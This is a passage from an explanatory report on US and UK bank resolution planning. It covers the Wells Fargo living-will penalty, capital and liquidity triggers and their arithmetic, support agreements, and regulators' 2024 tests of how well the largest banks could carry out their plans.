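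Another deficiency was that Wells Fargo had not finished identifying its shared services, the payment systems, technology and staff that keep its branches running. These may serve the whole country, and a buyer of the branches in one region would need them too. Wells Fargo therefore could not show that a regional unit would work under a new owner. The agencies warned that it would not be enough to state that the banking side of the group provided all such services.

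The last deficiency was in the bank's criteria for deciding which subsidiaries to have and what each should do. The agencies found these criteria too vague to lead to clear action. Wells Fargo had also adopted "Guiding Principles" that could put everyday commercial needs ahead of the needs of a bankruptcy.

Wells Fargo filed its revised submission in October 2016 and told regulators that it believed it had fixed all three deficiencies. It had created an office for the work and committed significant additional resources, according to a statement in HousingWire. The Federal Reserve and FDIC announced their decisions on December 13 in *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). They cleared the other four banks and accepted Wells Fargo's new process for checking its plan, but found that it had not remedied the deficiencies in shared services and the organisation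 of its subsidiaries. They objected that in places the bank offered only "a plan to eventually take the initial steps" needed to work out what to do. American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted* paraphrased them as saying that the bank had written a few sentences of aspirational guidance on the organisation of its subsidiaries.

The penalty took effect the same day. Wells Fargo could not establish a foreign bank or branch or acquire any nonbank subsidiary. The agencies gave it until March 31, 2017 to file another revision. If that revision also failed, they would cap the assets of its nonbank businesses, and separately those of its securities-dealing businesses, at their September 30, 2016 levels. If the deficiencies remained on December 13, 2018, the agencies could move to a forced sale.

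These limits interfered with Wells Fargo's plans, though they did not shrink its existing businesses. In August 2016 it had completed the purchase of a lending business in Australia and New Zealand from GE Capital, and in October it had bought Analytic Investors, a Los Angeles investment manager. The limits blocked further nonbank purchases, and the threatened cap would have restricted the growth of its existing nonbank businesses.

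A scandal at Wells Fargo may also explain both the failure and the penalty. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $190 million in fines and restitution after employees opened about two million accounts without customers' permission. Stumpf, its chief executive, stepped down in October, the month the repairs were due. Officials told reporters that the penalty had nothing to do with the scandal (CNN, 2016). People close to the process told American Banker anonymously that the scandal had probably distracted the bank at the worst time, and that the bank may have assigned too few people to the work from the start. Both accounts are plausible, though neither comes from a named participant.

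Others suspected that regulators simply wanted to get rid of multiple points of entry. Senior officials denied it, and later events give them some support. Wells Fargo filed its revised plan in March, and the agencies lifted the limits on April 24 (Federal Reserve and FDIC, *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017). The penalty had lasted 132 days. In its next quarterly report, the bank still named multiple points of entry as its preferred strategy. But it had also arranged for the parent to pass a substantial part of its assets to an intermediate company that could support the rest of the group, which is a feature of the single-point approach.

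Fauver could not tell whether this arrangement or some other improvement had satisfied the agencies. Their published explanation showed outsiders that Wells Fargo had made the repair demanded a year earlier, but very little about how. The agencies reported that the bank had built its map of shared services into its criteria for organising subsidiaries. They then described the criteria as clear, actionable and suited to the best alignment of entities and business lines, almost exactly the words they had used in their demand.

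### How much the penalty proves

All five banks fixed their deficiencies within about a year. When the agencies judged the next full plans in December 2017, they wanted more work from four of the eight banks but required none to resubmit, according to regreport.info. Wells Fargo (2017) announced that its plan had no deficiencies.

Wells Fargo's case is the best evidence that the threat of penalties mattered, because the agencies asked the bank for much the same things three times. In November 2014 they told it to prepare to keep shared services running and to write criteria for organising its subsidiaries. They called its failings "shortcomings", which had no immediate consequence, and the bank did not do enough to fix them. In April 2016 they called the failings "deficiencies" and set a deadline, threatening penalties if the bank missed it. The bank put more resources into the work but still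 fell short. The agencies then penalised it, and its next attempt satisfied them.

These cases don't isolate the effect of penalties. By 2017 Wells Fargo had more detailed instructions and more time, and the worst months of the accounts scandal may have passed. The agencies had also begun to publish their letters, so investors and competitors could see which banks had failed. The other four banks fixed their plans without being penalised. They may have feared the penalties, or they may only have needed a specific list of faults.

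Whatever the reason, this round had features that the 2014 round lacked. The agencies agreed on the finding, told each bank what to repair and by when, and said what would happen if it didn't. The first penalty was mild enough to impose without endangering the bank, and Wells Fargo could end it by doing work within its own control. Having that control also made the repairs easier than they might appear. Bank of America could answer the criticism of its triggers with a detailed project plan, and JPMorgan Chase could promise to amend the instructions for its directors instead of amending them by October. The agencies had obtained better plans, though some were still promises, and no bank had yet had to carry one out.

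It's much less clear that the agencies would use the severe penalties. They never imposed the asset cap on Wells Fargo under this process, and they have never ordered a bank to sell businesses because of a bad living will. To order a sale, they would have to keep agreeing for two years, decide which parts of the bank should go, and find buyers without causing the disruption that living wills are supposed to prevent. Wells Fargo, for example, had $1.9 trillion in assets in 2017. Stricter capital requirements would be simpler to impose, but a bank already in trouble might not be able to meet them.

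A penalty can influence banks without being used. Gould's account of this is useful because he opposes much of the system. He says the power to break up a bank helped turn nominally voluntary guidance into a binding requirement. The guidance affected how banks organised themselves and how much cash and capital they planned to hold. But those banks could comply at a cost they were willing to bear, so their compliance is weak evidence about what the agencies would do if a very large bank refused, or if the necessary repair would cost it more than a ban on acquisitions.

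## Numerical triggers and resources set aside in advance, 2016–2019

On April 13, 2016, the day they announced the five rejections, the FDIC and Federal Reserve also told the eight largest American banking groups what their next plans should contain. Before then, a bank could write that its parent company would support its subsidiaries and file for bankruptcy in good time. In their *Guidance for 2017 §165(d) Annual Resolution Plan Submissions*, the agencies asked each bank to estimate how much money this would take, hold it in suitable places, and name the point at which its directors would have to act. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb thought banks would now have to show, at an "almost step-by-step" level, that they could carry out their plans.

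### Letting only the parent fail

By 2019 all eight banks had built their plans around a "single point of entry" strategy, in which the parent company sends capital and cash to its important subsidiaries as losses mount, then files for bankruptcy alone. Because only the parent is in bankruptcy, courts in different countries should have no reason to start competing proceedings.

For this to work, the parent needs investors who can take large losses without causing a panic. In November 2015 the Federal Reserve proposed a rule requiring the largest groups to maintain a minimum amount of capital and long-term debt, together known as total loss-absorbing capacity. Long-term debt is useful because its holders, unlike depositors, can't demand their money back overnight.

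Part of this capacity has to reach the subsidiaries. Suppose a subsidiary has $100 billion of assets. Outsiders have lent it $90 billion, its parent has lent it $6 billion, and the remaining $4 billion is the parent's investment as owner. If the subsidiary loses $5 billion, it owes $96 billion but has only $95 billion of assets. If the parent then cancels its loan, the subsidiary owes $90 billion, which is $5 billion less than its assets. The outsiders lose nothing, and the parent passes the whole loss on to its own shareholders and bondholders.

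### The four measures

A subsidiary can fail because its losses exceed its capital (its assets minus its debts) or because it runs out of liquidity (cash and assets, such as government bonds, that it can quickly turn into cash). The agencies therefore asked each bank to measure how much capital and liquidity it held before a failure and how much its subsidiaries would need afterwards.

| Measure | Full name | What the bank works out |
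|---|---|---|
| RLAP | Resolution liquidity adequacy and positioning | How much liquidity each important subsidiary has, and where the money to cover any gap is |
| RLEN | Resolution liquidity execution need | How much liquidity the subsidiaries would need once the parent is in bankruptcy |
| RCAP | Resolution capital adequacy and positioning | How much loss-absorbing capital and debt the group has, and how much is already in each subsidiary |
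| RCEN | Resolution capital execution need | How much capital each subsidiary would need once the parent is in bankruptcy |

For RLAP, the bank treats each important subsidiary as standing alone and projects its payments over at least 30 days of stress. The parent should hold enough liquid assets to cover the sum of the subsidiaries' shortfalls, without assuming that one subsidiary's surplus can fill another's gap. For example, if a London subsidiary would run $10 billion short and a New York subsidiary would have $15 billion to spare, the parent should still hold $10 billion. This removes an assumption that could have caused the earlier plans to fail, namely that cash would move freely across borders during a crisis.

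RLEN has two main parts. The first is the minimum each subsidiary needs for daily operations, such as paying staff and settling trades before incoming payments arrive. The second is its peak funding need, which is the largest gap between money going out and money coming in before the subsidiary stabilises. The bank has to forecast these flows day by day because a subsidiary that would recover all its cash within two months could still fail in the second week.

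RCAP involves a trade-off over where a bank holds its capital. Capital already in a subsidiary is certain to be there, but it can't cover losses elsewhere in the group. The parent can send the capital it holds wherever the group needs it, but it might not do so. The agencies told banks not to rely entirely on either.

For RCEN, a bank has to restore each subsidiary to a level at which others would still deal with it. A regulated subsidiary should meet the standard for a "well-capitalized" institution, and one without capital rules should be about as sound as a company with an investment-grade credit rating. The bank has to forecast losses conservatively, but the agencies did not require the forecast total to exceed the loss-absorbing capacity that the Federal Reserve's proposed rule would demand, so a bank could satisfy them without considering losses too large for that capacity to cover.

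### How an estimate becomes a deadline

Directors of a failing bank may put off bankruptcy in the hope of a buyer or a calmer market, but waiting uses up the cash that the plan depends on. To counter this, the FDIC and Federal Reserve asked banks to set triggers based on at least capital, liquidity and market measures, each linked to a specific action. Early triggers would alert senior managers and the board. Later ones would start the transfer of support to the subsidiaries and then the bankruptcy filing. Each bank also had to write "playbooks" for its directors, naming who would act and by when, and explaining how these actions fitted the directors' legal duties. The most important trigger was based on RLEN, the amount of liquid assets the group needs to carry out the plan. The parent should file before the group's liquid assets fall below that amount.

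An invented bank has $300 billion of liquid assets. It estimates that it needs $180 billion to carry out its plan, and $20 billion is leaving each day. It can lose $120 billion before it reaches the trigger:

(300 − 180) ÷ 20 = 6 days

The cash would last 15 days, so without a trigger the directors could easily believe they had two weeks. After the sixth day, however, they would be spending money the subsidiaries need to survive the bankruptcy.

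If withdrawals double to $40 billion a day, the bank reaches the same $180 billion trigger in three days, so the directors have half as long to prepare. Suppose the lawyers need four days to write the bankruptcy petition and the urgent requests to the court. At $20 billion a day, they have to start two days into the run, when the bank has $260 billion left. At $40 billion a day, they would have to start at $340 billion, which is more than the bank had when the run began. The agencies therefore wanted the early triggers to leave enough time for the preparations.

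Suppose withdrawals are again $20 billion a day, but the bank has estimated that it needs $180 billion when it really needs $210 billion. It should file after four and a half days. The directors follow the plan and file on the sixth day with $180 billion, leaving the subsidiaries $30 billion short. Careful monitoring of the bank's cash would not reveal the mistake, which is in the estimate of what happens after the filing.

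Such mistakes are likely. Gould, whom banks had hired to check these models, called them "highly assumptions-driven" and less rigorous than other financial models. The agencies later asked banks what they would do if their resources were far below the estimated need. In a statement on the 2026 feedback letters, Gould (2026) objected to these "contingency strategies" as another layer of planning and predicted that a giant bank's failure would almost certainly not follow its plan.

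Banks worried that a trigger could send a firm into bankruptcy when it could have survived. One commenter asked the Federal Reserve and FDIC to let banks adjust their estimates during a real crisis. The agencies agreed, and in the FDIC's *Resolution Plan FAQs* they told banks to base the estimates in their plans on the severe recession scenario used in stress tests, but to use methods that could account for different conditions in a crisis. In *Final Guidance for the 2019* (2019), which also covers later plans, the agencies called this flexibility a meaningful safeguard against false alarms.

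It also gives optimistic managers a way to postpone the decision. If the invented bank's managers lower their estimate from $180 billion to $140 billion during the run, they move the trigger from the sixth day to the eighth. That may be right if the recession is milder than the one in the plan, but if the original estimate was right, the delay uses up $40 billion that the subsidiaries needed. The agencies told banks to have their method for estimating capital needs independently reviewed, but a review in a quiet year does not settle who should approve a new estimate during a run.

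### Contracts that limit later choices

Even after a trigger is reached, the parent's board could refuse to send money to the subsidiaries. The parent's creditors could also try to block the transfer, since they would see it as giving away the parent's last assets just before it fails to repay them. Courts can undo some such transfers, including certain payments that an insolvent company makes for too little in return or that favour one creditor over others. In 2016 the agencies asked banks to analyse these legal risks and consider three remedies: placing money in the subsidiaries beforehand, creating an intermediate holding company, and signing a contract that obliges the parent to provide support. Wells Fargo had adopted an intermediate holding company by 2017.

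The agencies suggested that such a contract have clear triggers that match the bank's estimates of its capital and liquidity needs. They also suggested that the parent pledge enough collateral to cover everything it has promised, and keep adjusting the amount as values change. The contract could also set the damages in advance, so that nobody would have to calculate them during a crisis.

Under these secured support agreements, the parent owes the money when the trigger is met, and directors who refuse to pay it are breaking a contract. Once the parent has paid, it may have too little left for its own creditors, which makes filing for bankruptcy much harder to avoid. A director who wants to delay has to dispute the trigger or the estimate behind it.

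Banks argued that these agreements should let them keep less money in each subsidiary and more in a shared pool. The Federal Reserve and FDIC did not change their expectations, describing the agreements as untested and "an imperfect substitute" for resources already in place. A British regulator can see and control money already in London, but has to trust that a promised payment will arrive from New York. If that regulator feels safe, it has less reason to seize other assets within its reach. The agencies also acknowledged that putting too much money in one country could leave it trapped there when another subsidiary needed it.

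Derivatives posed a different problem, because a contract with a subsidiary may allow the other side to cancel if the parent goes bankrupt, even if the subsidiary is still paying on time. A single-point-of-entry plan relies on putting the parent into bankruptcy, so carrying it out would risk cancellations like those that followed Lehman's failure.

The industry responded with the 2015 Universal Resolution Stay Protocol, published by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body. Firms that sign it agree to limits on their right to cancel contracts with each other when one of them, or its parent, enters resolution. Signing saves them from renegotiating each contract separately. Federal rules require the largest banks to put similar limits in their contracts, either through the protocol or by another method. The Federal Reserve and FDIC asked each bank to explain how it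 had complied and how this affected its strategy.

The protocol also protects the firms that have to wait. A parent often guarantees its subsidiary's derivatives, and that guarantee loses much of its value when the parent goes bankrupt. To address this, the parent can ask the court to rank the guarantee above its ordinary debts. The request has to be ready before the bankruptcy filing, which is another reason for the triggers to come early. Even with this protection, nobody has to sign new contracts with the subsidiary after the old ones end.

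The support agreements and the protocol turn some of a plan's assumptions about how people will behave into obligations that a court can enforce. Neither has been tested in the failure of one of the eight banks. The agencies wrote in 2019 that the single-point strategy as a whole was also "untested".

### What living wills changed at the banks

Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs that living wills worked. A living will that makes a rescue less likely should raise the bank's funding costs, because investors bear more of the risk.

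Cetorelli and Traina (2018), in *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, tested this for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They used data from 2009 to 2016 on 159 publicly listed American banks, 23 of which had to file living wills. They compared each of the 23 with a weighted mix of banks that didn't have to file, chosen mainly because its funding costs had followed a similar path before the first plans were due. They then measured how far each bank diverged from its comparison. Filing deadlines varied with bank size, from July 2012 to December 2013, which helped separate the effect of living wills from that of other events.

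The banks' annual cost of funding rose by an average of 22 basis points (0.22 percentage points) relative to the comparison banks. The increase was about a tenth of the banks' total funding costs and, multiplied by the size of each bank, came to about $42 billion a year. Citigroup accounted for roughly a third of that, with an estimated increase of 76 basis points, while the estimates for Wells Fargo and Bank of New York Mellon were 9 and 1. The increase tended to be larger at banks that had posed more risk to the financial system in 2011, as one would expect if those banks had benefited most from the hope of a rescue.

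Most of the increase was in the return that shareholders demanded, which rose by about 80 basis points. The cost of deposits did not measurably change. Cetorelli and Traina treated this as a check on their method, since deposit insurance protects most ordinary depositors whether or not the government rescues the bank. The published version, *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (2021), also examined interest rates on newly issued bonds and found that the affected banks paid about 20 basis points more than other American financial firms after the policy was announced.

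The estimate has two main weaknesses. First, the largest banks have no close equivalents among exempt banks. The 23 had an average stock market value of about $41 billion before the policy, compared with $9 billion for their artificial counterparts. Second, as the authors acknowledged, the same large banks also came under stress tests and tighter capital and liquidity rules at around this time. *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (2018), a summary for general readers in Liberty Street Economics, argued that the estimate probably understates the effect on expected rescues, because living wills should also make banks safer and hence cheaper to fund. But other new rules may still have caused part of the increase.

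The study counts living wills as starting in 2012 and 2013, and its data end in 2016, the year of the new guidance, so it provides almost no evidence about the triggers and support agreements. If the estimate is right, investors began to doubt that banks would be rescued while regulators still considered many of the plans unrealistic. Investors may have been reacting more to the direction of policy than to the quality of any bank's plan.

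Later research found a similar change in investors' expectations but did not attribute it specifically to living wills. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimated that, for a given risk of insolvency, the American banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system paid about 170 percent more for wholesale debt, such as bonds, than before the 2008 crisis. The implied chance that the government would not rescue an insolvent bank had more than doubled. The data ran from 2001 to 2022, according to the Australian National University, where two of the researchers work.

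The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, concluded in 2021 that the post-crisis reforms had reduced the risk to the financial system and banks' incentive to take risks in the expectation of a rescue. It relied largely on indirect evidence because few banks had gone through resolution. Hellwig (2021), replying to an earlier draft in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, disagreed that the problem was close to solved and argued that the FSB had taken too narrow a view of what bank capital is for. Market prices can show what investors expect a government to do, but investors may be wrong about what officials will do in a panic.

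Changes in the banks' legal structures are easier to observe. *Complexity in Large U.S. Banks* (Goldberg and Meehl, 2020) compared the fifty largest American banking groups in 2007 and 2017. The average number of legal entities in a group fell from 232 to 189, and the number in the most complex group fell from 2,834 to 1,258. Average assets rose from $178 billion to $252 billion. The groups still operated in about as many lines of business and countries as in 2007, and Goldberg and Meehl concluded that the big ones remained very complex.

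That comparison can't show what caused the simplification, since it spans the financial crisis and every reform that followed. *Bank Complexity, Governance, and Risk* (Correa and Goldberg, 2020) came closer by comparing changes at banks that had to file living wills with changes at banks that did not, using data from 2009 to 2018. The filers ended up with roughly 15 percent fewer legal entities than they would otherwise have had. It found no significant change in the average bank's range of businesses or countries.

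Correa and Goldberg also found that the filers came to pose less risk to the financial system, particularly those that had started with the most complicated structures. But the filers became more exposed to liquidity shortages. Correa and Goldberg suggested that complexity can help a bank by giving it more varied sources of funding, so simplifying a bank may make its failure less damaging but leave it more vulnerable to a funding squeeze.

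The number of legal entities in a bank is only a rough guide to how hard it would be to wind down. Lehman's 209 registered subsidiaries were not far from the 2017 average for the fifty largest groups, though the two counts may use different definitions. The studies of legal structure also do not measure how much a group's subsidiaries depend on each other.

### Requirements that began as guidance

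The four measures affect how much money a bank holds and where, so they cost money even if the bank never fails. Regulators usually publish a proposal for such a requirement and consider comments before it takes effect, as the Federal Reserve did with its rule on loss-absorbing debt. The agencies instead introduced the four measures through guidance and feedback letters, and according to Gould created the concepts "from whole cloth". He argued that the estimates could help determine when and how one of the country's largest banks enters bankruptcy, although no binding rule contains them.

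The Federal Reserve and FDIC held that guidance "does not have the force and effect of law", but in 2016 they had warned that they could reject a plan that did not satisfactorily address the weaknesses listed in the guidance. The banks had already built much of the guidance into their plans by the time the agencies asked for comments in 2018, in *Resolution Planning Guidance for Eight Large, Complex U.S. Banking Organizations*.

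The agencies reviewed six comments and revised the sections on payments and derivatives in response. They adopted none of the suggested changes to the capital and liquidity measures, but said they would keep considering them and would seek public comment before taking any further action on capital and liquidity.

Earlier consultation would have let outsiders question the assumptions before banks started moving money to satisfy them. An obvious one to question was the decision not to make banks plan for losses larger than their required cushion. Consultation might not have made the estimates much more accurate, because nobody had data from the failure of a bank this large under such a plan.

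## Tests of whether banks could carry out their plans, 2019–2024

By 2019 the eight largest American banking groups had set triggers, signed support agreements and estimated how much money each subsidiary would need after the parent's bankruptcy. To use these preparations, a failing bank would have to redo the estimates within days, under conditions nobody had chosen in advance. Regulators, who had mostly judged the plans by reading them, now began asking banks to produce the estimates on demand. In 2024 they reported faults at four of the eight groups.

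### Fewer plans and narrower questions

After Congress raised the asset threshold for living wills in 2018, the Federal Reserve and FDIC rewrote their joint rule in 2019. They dropped the annual filing requirement, which the GAO had criticised, though they had already been extending deadlines to leave at least two years between plans.

Under the new rule, the eight largest groups alternate between a full plan and a "targeted" one. A targeted plan covers capital, liquidity, the method for recapitalising subsidiaries and any material changes at the bank, according to the Federal Reserve (2019). It also includes answers to questions that the agencies choose for that round, so they can examine every bank on one subject without making it describe its whole business again. The rule also set the twelve-month limit for the agencies' feedback, according to the FDIC's *Amendments to Joint Resolution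 Plan Rule*.

Some of the less risky groups file a plan every three years but a full plan only every six. Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the rule and objected particularly to that six-year interval, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reported in *Resolution Planning Requirements* (2019). Several commenters on the proposal warned that a bank could change faster than its plan. One wanted the agencies to keep the old rule until a downturn had tested it. Others opposed exempting large regional banks from the requirement, and several such banks failed four years later.

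The rule also formally defined deficiencies and shortcomings, the two grades of finding that the agencies had used in 2016. If one agency finds a deficiency and the other finds only a shortcoming, the result is a shortcoming, as happened with Citigroup in 2024.

### Data that a bank could not rely on

In December 2019 the agencies found no deficiencies at the eight banks but identified shortcomings at all except Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Those six banks could not show that they would reliably produce the data their strategies needed under stress, such as the capital and liquidity of important subsidiaries, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies find no deficiencies in resolution plans from the largest banks* (2019).

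In normal times a bank produces such figures on a schedule, and its staff have time to correct errors by hand. During a run, directors may need to know by the next morning how much cash the London subsidiary has left. Each day staff spend reconciling databases, the bank gets closer to the point where it should file for bankruptcy. The agencies gave the six banks until March 31, 2020 to submit plans to fix the problem, and told all eight that the next review would focus on testing.

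The regulators ran tests while reviewing the 2021 plans. In November 2022 they announced a shortcoming at Citigroup, warning that its handling of data could "materially impact" its ability to carry out its plan, as quoted in InvestmentNews' *Citi's wind-down plan doesn't make the grade, says FDIC*. The bank accepted the finding. Citi (2022) said that it had closed its 2019 shortcoming and was making significant investments in its data. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said that readiness for resolution was "not just passing a paper test".

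Citigroup's data problem extended well beyond its living will. In October 2020 the Federal Reserve had issued a consent order, a formal order that a bank agrees to obey, over many of the same weaknesses. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2026) later told Citigroup they did not expect the living-will shortcoming to be resolved until the bank had dealt with the weaknesses cited in that order. The shortcoming was still unresolved in May 2026, nearly five years after Citigroup filed the plan.

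### How examiners tested the derivatives plans

The eight banks filed their next plans in July 2023, and this time the examiners concentrated on derivatives. If a bank's parent company went bankrupt, the bank's trading subsidiaries would have to shrink. They could let some contracts expire, pay counterparties to end others, and transfer the rest to other firms (novation). To estimate how much capital (RCEN) and liquidity (RLEN) its subsidiaries would need after the bankruptcy filing, the bank has to forecast the time and money each of these steps would take.

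The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024) explained in their letter to Citigroup how they had tested such a forecast. They gave the bank a scenario that differed from the one in its plan and a short time to simulate unwinding its derivatives and trading positions (the "fast run"). The bank then repeated the simulation with more time to validate the information through its usual controls (the "slow run"). The agencies wanted to know whether the bank could produce accurate figures quickly when conditions changed. They did not publish the deadlines or the scenario.

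Comparing the two runs helps locate a fault. If only the hurried answer is wrong, the bank has sound models but depends on checks that take too long for a crisis. If both are wrong, extra time would not have helped. The published letters do not report the two runs' results separately, so outsiders can't tell which problem a bank had.

Citigroup's systems could not take in updated stress scenarios and assumptions. Its data were unreliable, and the controls meant to compensate for this failed. As a result, its estimates of RCEN and RLEN were "materially inaccurate". An error in RLEN can cause the parent company to file for bankruptcy too late.

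The agencies found that JPMorgan Chase could not update certain economic conditions in time when it calculated each subsidiary's needs. They also found that its calculations did not accurately reflect the funding assumptions in its own support agreement, which was a binding promise to fund its subsidiaries. JPMorgan was therefore miscalculating what the agreement required. *The Fed and FDIC Wake Up Suddenly to the Threat of Derivatives* (Martens and Martens, 2024) reprints the relevant passage of the letter.

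When Bank of America estimated its resource needs, it could not use dates outside its normal production process for spot derivatives and trading positions, according to a summary by Reuters reporter Niket Nishant. This mattered because a bank can fail on a day for which its systems do not normally produce these figures. In a 2026 letter quoted by Banking Dive, the agencies credited the bank with developing the ability to use such dates.

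Goldman Sachs could not divide its portfolio finely enough to measure how long it would take to exit its trades and how much that would cost. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024) told the bank that these estimates needed to account for the features of individual trades. Goldman had instead assumed that all its positions would transfer to other firms at the end of the resolution period.

Such an assumption can mislead a bank even if the bank estimates the total cost correctly. Suppose a bank expects to pay other firms $6 billion to take over its derivatives. If it assumes that it will transfer every contract at the end of an eighteen-month wind-down, its forecast will show none of these payments in the early months. But it might have to transfer its simpler contracts at the end of the second month, at a cost of $4 billion. It would need that money sixteen months earlier than planned, perhaps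 while customers were still withdrawing cash.

The agencies also found that Goldman had let a UCC-1 filing lapse. A UCC-1 is a public notice of a claim on particular collateral, and a creditor who doesn't keep it current can lose priority in a bankruptcy. The agencies warned that the lapse could have undermined parts of Goldman's strategy that relied on its support agreement. A cash-flow simulation would not have revealed the lapse, which is a reason to keep reading the documents as well as running tests.

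The banks passed other parts of the review. Citigroup and Goldman Sachs coped when the agencies changed the conditions in a test of collateral management, and showed that their daily cash forecasts could support decisions in a resolution. The agencies found no weaknesses at the four remaining banks, which included Wells Fargo, the only one of the eight they had ever penalised over a living will.

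### Why the agencies disagreed about Citigroup

The Federal Reserve and FDIC jointly found shortcomings in the plans of Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. They agreed on what was wrong with Citigroup's plan but not on how serious it was. The FDIC cited the "magnitude and impact" of the data and calculation problems, called them a deficiency and judged the plan not credible. The Federal Reserve called them a shortcoming, and the joint letter does not explain its view further. *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2024) explained that the milder finding, a shortcoming, prevailed. Citigroup therefore avoided resubmitting its plan and risking restrictions, according to Reuters (2024).

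Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, opposed his own agency's finding and gave the clearest public argument for the milder finding. He pointed out that Citigroup's problems with data and controls were longstanding, and that its supervisors already had several enforcement actions under way (*Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill*, 2024). The bank was also partway through a multiyear repair that covered the faults in its living will. On this view, another legal process would have added little. The time Citigroup has needed partly supports this view, since a bank that could not repair its data in five years would hardly have done so in the 90 days that normally follow a deficiency.

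But the legal test is whether a plan would work, and a bank's efforts to improve its plan do not help if the bank fails before finishing them. Citigroup could not reliably calculate the figures on which a bankruptcy filing would depend. The two agencies partly shared this worry, writing that they had "significant concerns" about how long the data repairs would take. If regulators treat a slow repair as a reason for a milder finding, the banks with the deepest problems may be the least likely to face a penalty.

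The agencies asked more of Citigroup than of the other banks whose letters describe the required repairs. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase had to report on their own internal validation and testing. Citigroup also had to provide independent confirmation that it had finished the work, its controls functioned and its results were reliable. The agencies thought it should send regular progress reports to them and its board, highlighting any missed deadlines. Citi (2024) replied that it was fully committed to fixing the issues and acknowledged that it had needed to speed up its work on data quality.

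All four banks had until July 2025 to show that they had fixed the derivatives problems, and the agencies declared the problems fixed in May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). That was almost three years after the banks filed the faulty plans. A longer cycle gives banks time for serious repairs but leaves them operating with known weaknesses in the meantime.

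### Making banks test themselves

Examiners can test only a small part of a bank in each review. In the 2024 letters to Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, the agencies therefore asked for an "assurance framework", meaning the policies and management structure through which a bank identifies what it must be able to do in a resolution, tests whether it can, and reports the results. They suggested five elements:

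- The bank identifies what it must be able to do to carry out its preferred strategy.
- It analyses how well it can do these things now, and what any limits would mean for the strategy.
- It confirms that its directors and senior managers could rely on the data, systems and calculations they would use to make decisions.
- It encourages independent review and challenge.
- It collects the problems it finds, repairs them, and reports them to people senior enough to act.

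The agencies wrote that a framework "could include" these elements, but said they would evaluate each bank's framework in the next round, so a bank would have had little reason to treat the list as optional. Both banks had already run simulations and "tabletop" exercises, in which managers talk through an imagined crisis, but the agencies wanted regular testing that would check the underlying data and lead to fixing any problems found.

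When the agencies later confirmed the repairs at Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, they relied on the new plans and on reports from the banks' own risk managers and internal auditors. These reviewers are independent in the sense that they do not build the forecasting models, so they can catch mistakes that the builders miss. However, they work for the bank whose plan they are checking, and outsiders cannot read their reports.

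A bank can also describe its faults more mildly in public than regulators do. In the public section of its next plan, JPMorgan Chase (2025) said its shortcoming concerned "further enhancement" of its forecasting. A reader would need the agencies' letter to learn that the bank had failed to update its figures in time during a test.

### The British approach

Under Britain's Resolvability Assessment Framework, which the Bank of England first published in July 2019, each major bank assesses its own preparations for failure and publishes a summary. The Bank of England then publishes its view of that bank's preparations, as it explains in *Resolvability assessment and disclosures*. Investors can compare the two accounts.

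The framework requires a bank to be able to achieve three outcomes: having adequate financial resources for a resolution, continuing its business while the authorities resolve and restructure it, and coordinating and communicating effectively, both internally and with the authorities and markets. These overlap with the American requirements, but an American 165(d) plan has to work in a bankruptcy court. The Bank of England would run the resolution of a major British bank itself, so it is checking preparations that it expects to use.

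The second assessment, the Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024), covered Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest, Santander UK, Standard Chartered and Virgin Money UK, and reported significant progress. GlobalCapital's *Bank of England flags 'shortcomings' and 'areas for enhancement'* reported that one bank had a shortcoming and five had areas to improve. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Confident in UK Banks' Crisis Plans* (2024), the Bank of England concluded that a major bank that failed that day could "remain open", with shareholders and investors bearing the costs before public funds. This is a much bolder public conclusion than the American agencies usually offer; in 2019 they called resolving a large bank "challenging and unprecedented".

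The Bank of England also wanted more testing, and proposed to delay its third assessment by a year, to 2026–27, partly to give banks time for it. It planned to use the findings of the banks' own assurance work in that assessment, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes letter to CFOs on firms' preparations* (2026). RegAlert's *Letter on firms' preparations for the third Resolvability Assessment Framework (RAF) assessment* (2026) reported that it also planned four targeted tests. One concerned the data needed for a "bail-in", in which the authorities impose losses on a bank's investors so that the bank can stay open. The others covered restructuring plans, services for businesses that the bank sells, and access to payment and settlement systems. Banks had to report by October 2, 2026, and the Bank of England's findings were due by June 2027.

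Both the British and American authorities publish findings about named banks, and the American agencies have done so since 2016. The main difference is that a British bank must also state publicly how prepared it thinks it is, and the authority that would take charge if it failed may contradict it. This gives the bank a reason to be candid, though it may also encourage cautious wording that is hard to contradict.

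### What a drill can and cannot show

The 2024 tests found faults that earlier reviews had not reported. The 2019 review had found no shortcomings at Goldman Sachs or JPMorgan Chase. Changing the scenario exposed the faults. A bank can spend months refining its calculations for the conditions in its plan, and a reader will see only the finished result. If an examiner changes the conditions and asks for a quick answer, the bank has to show that its systems can redo the calculation.

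Even so, the bank's calculations depend on assumptions. If an examiner tells it to assume withdrawals of $10 billion, but frightened counterparties would actually withdraw $30 billion, the bank would have far too little money in a real crisis even if it had completed the exercise correctly.

The agencies tried to address this in their next review by asking banks what they would do if their subsidiaries needed more money than the group had available. Citigroup and Goldman Sachs identified the shortfall and found ways to cover it, including faster asset sales and loans from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks. The exercise tested whether managers could recognise the problem, inform the board and direct money to the right subsidiary, but it did not require them to find a buyer for the assets while other banks were also selling.

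People also behave differently when they know nothing is at stake. In a drill, a director can approve a bankruptcy filing without wiping out any shareholders, and employees do not have to worry about their jobs. Surprise can make an exercise more realistic, but a regulator cannot stage a convincing run on a real bank without risking an actual run.

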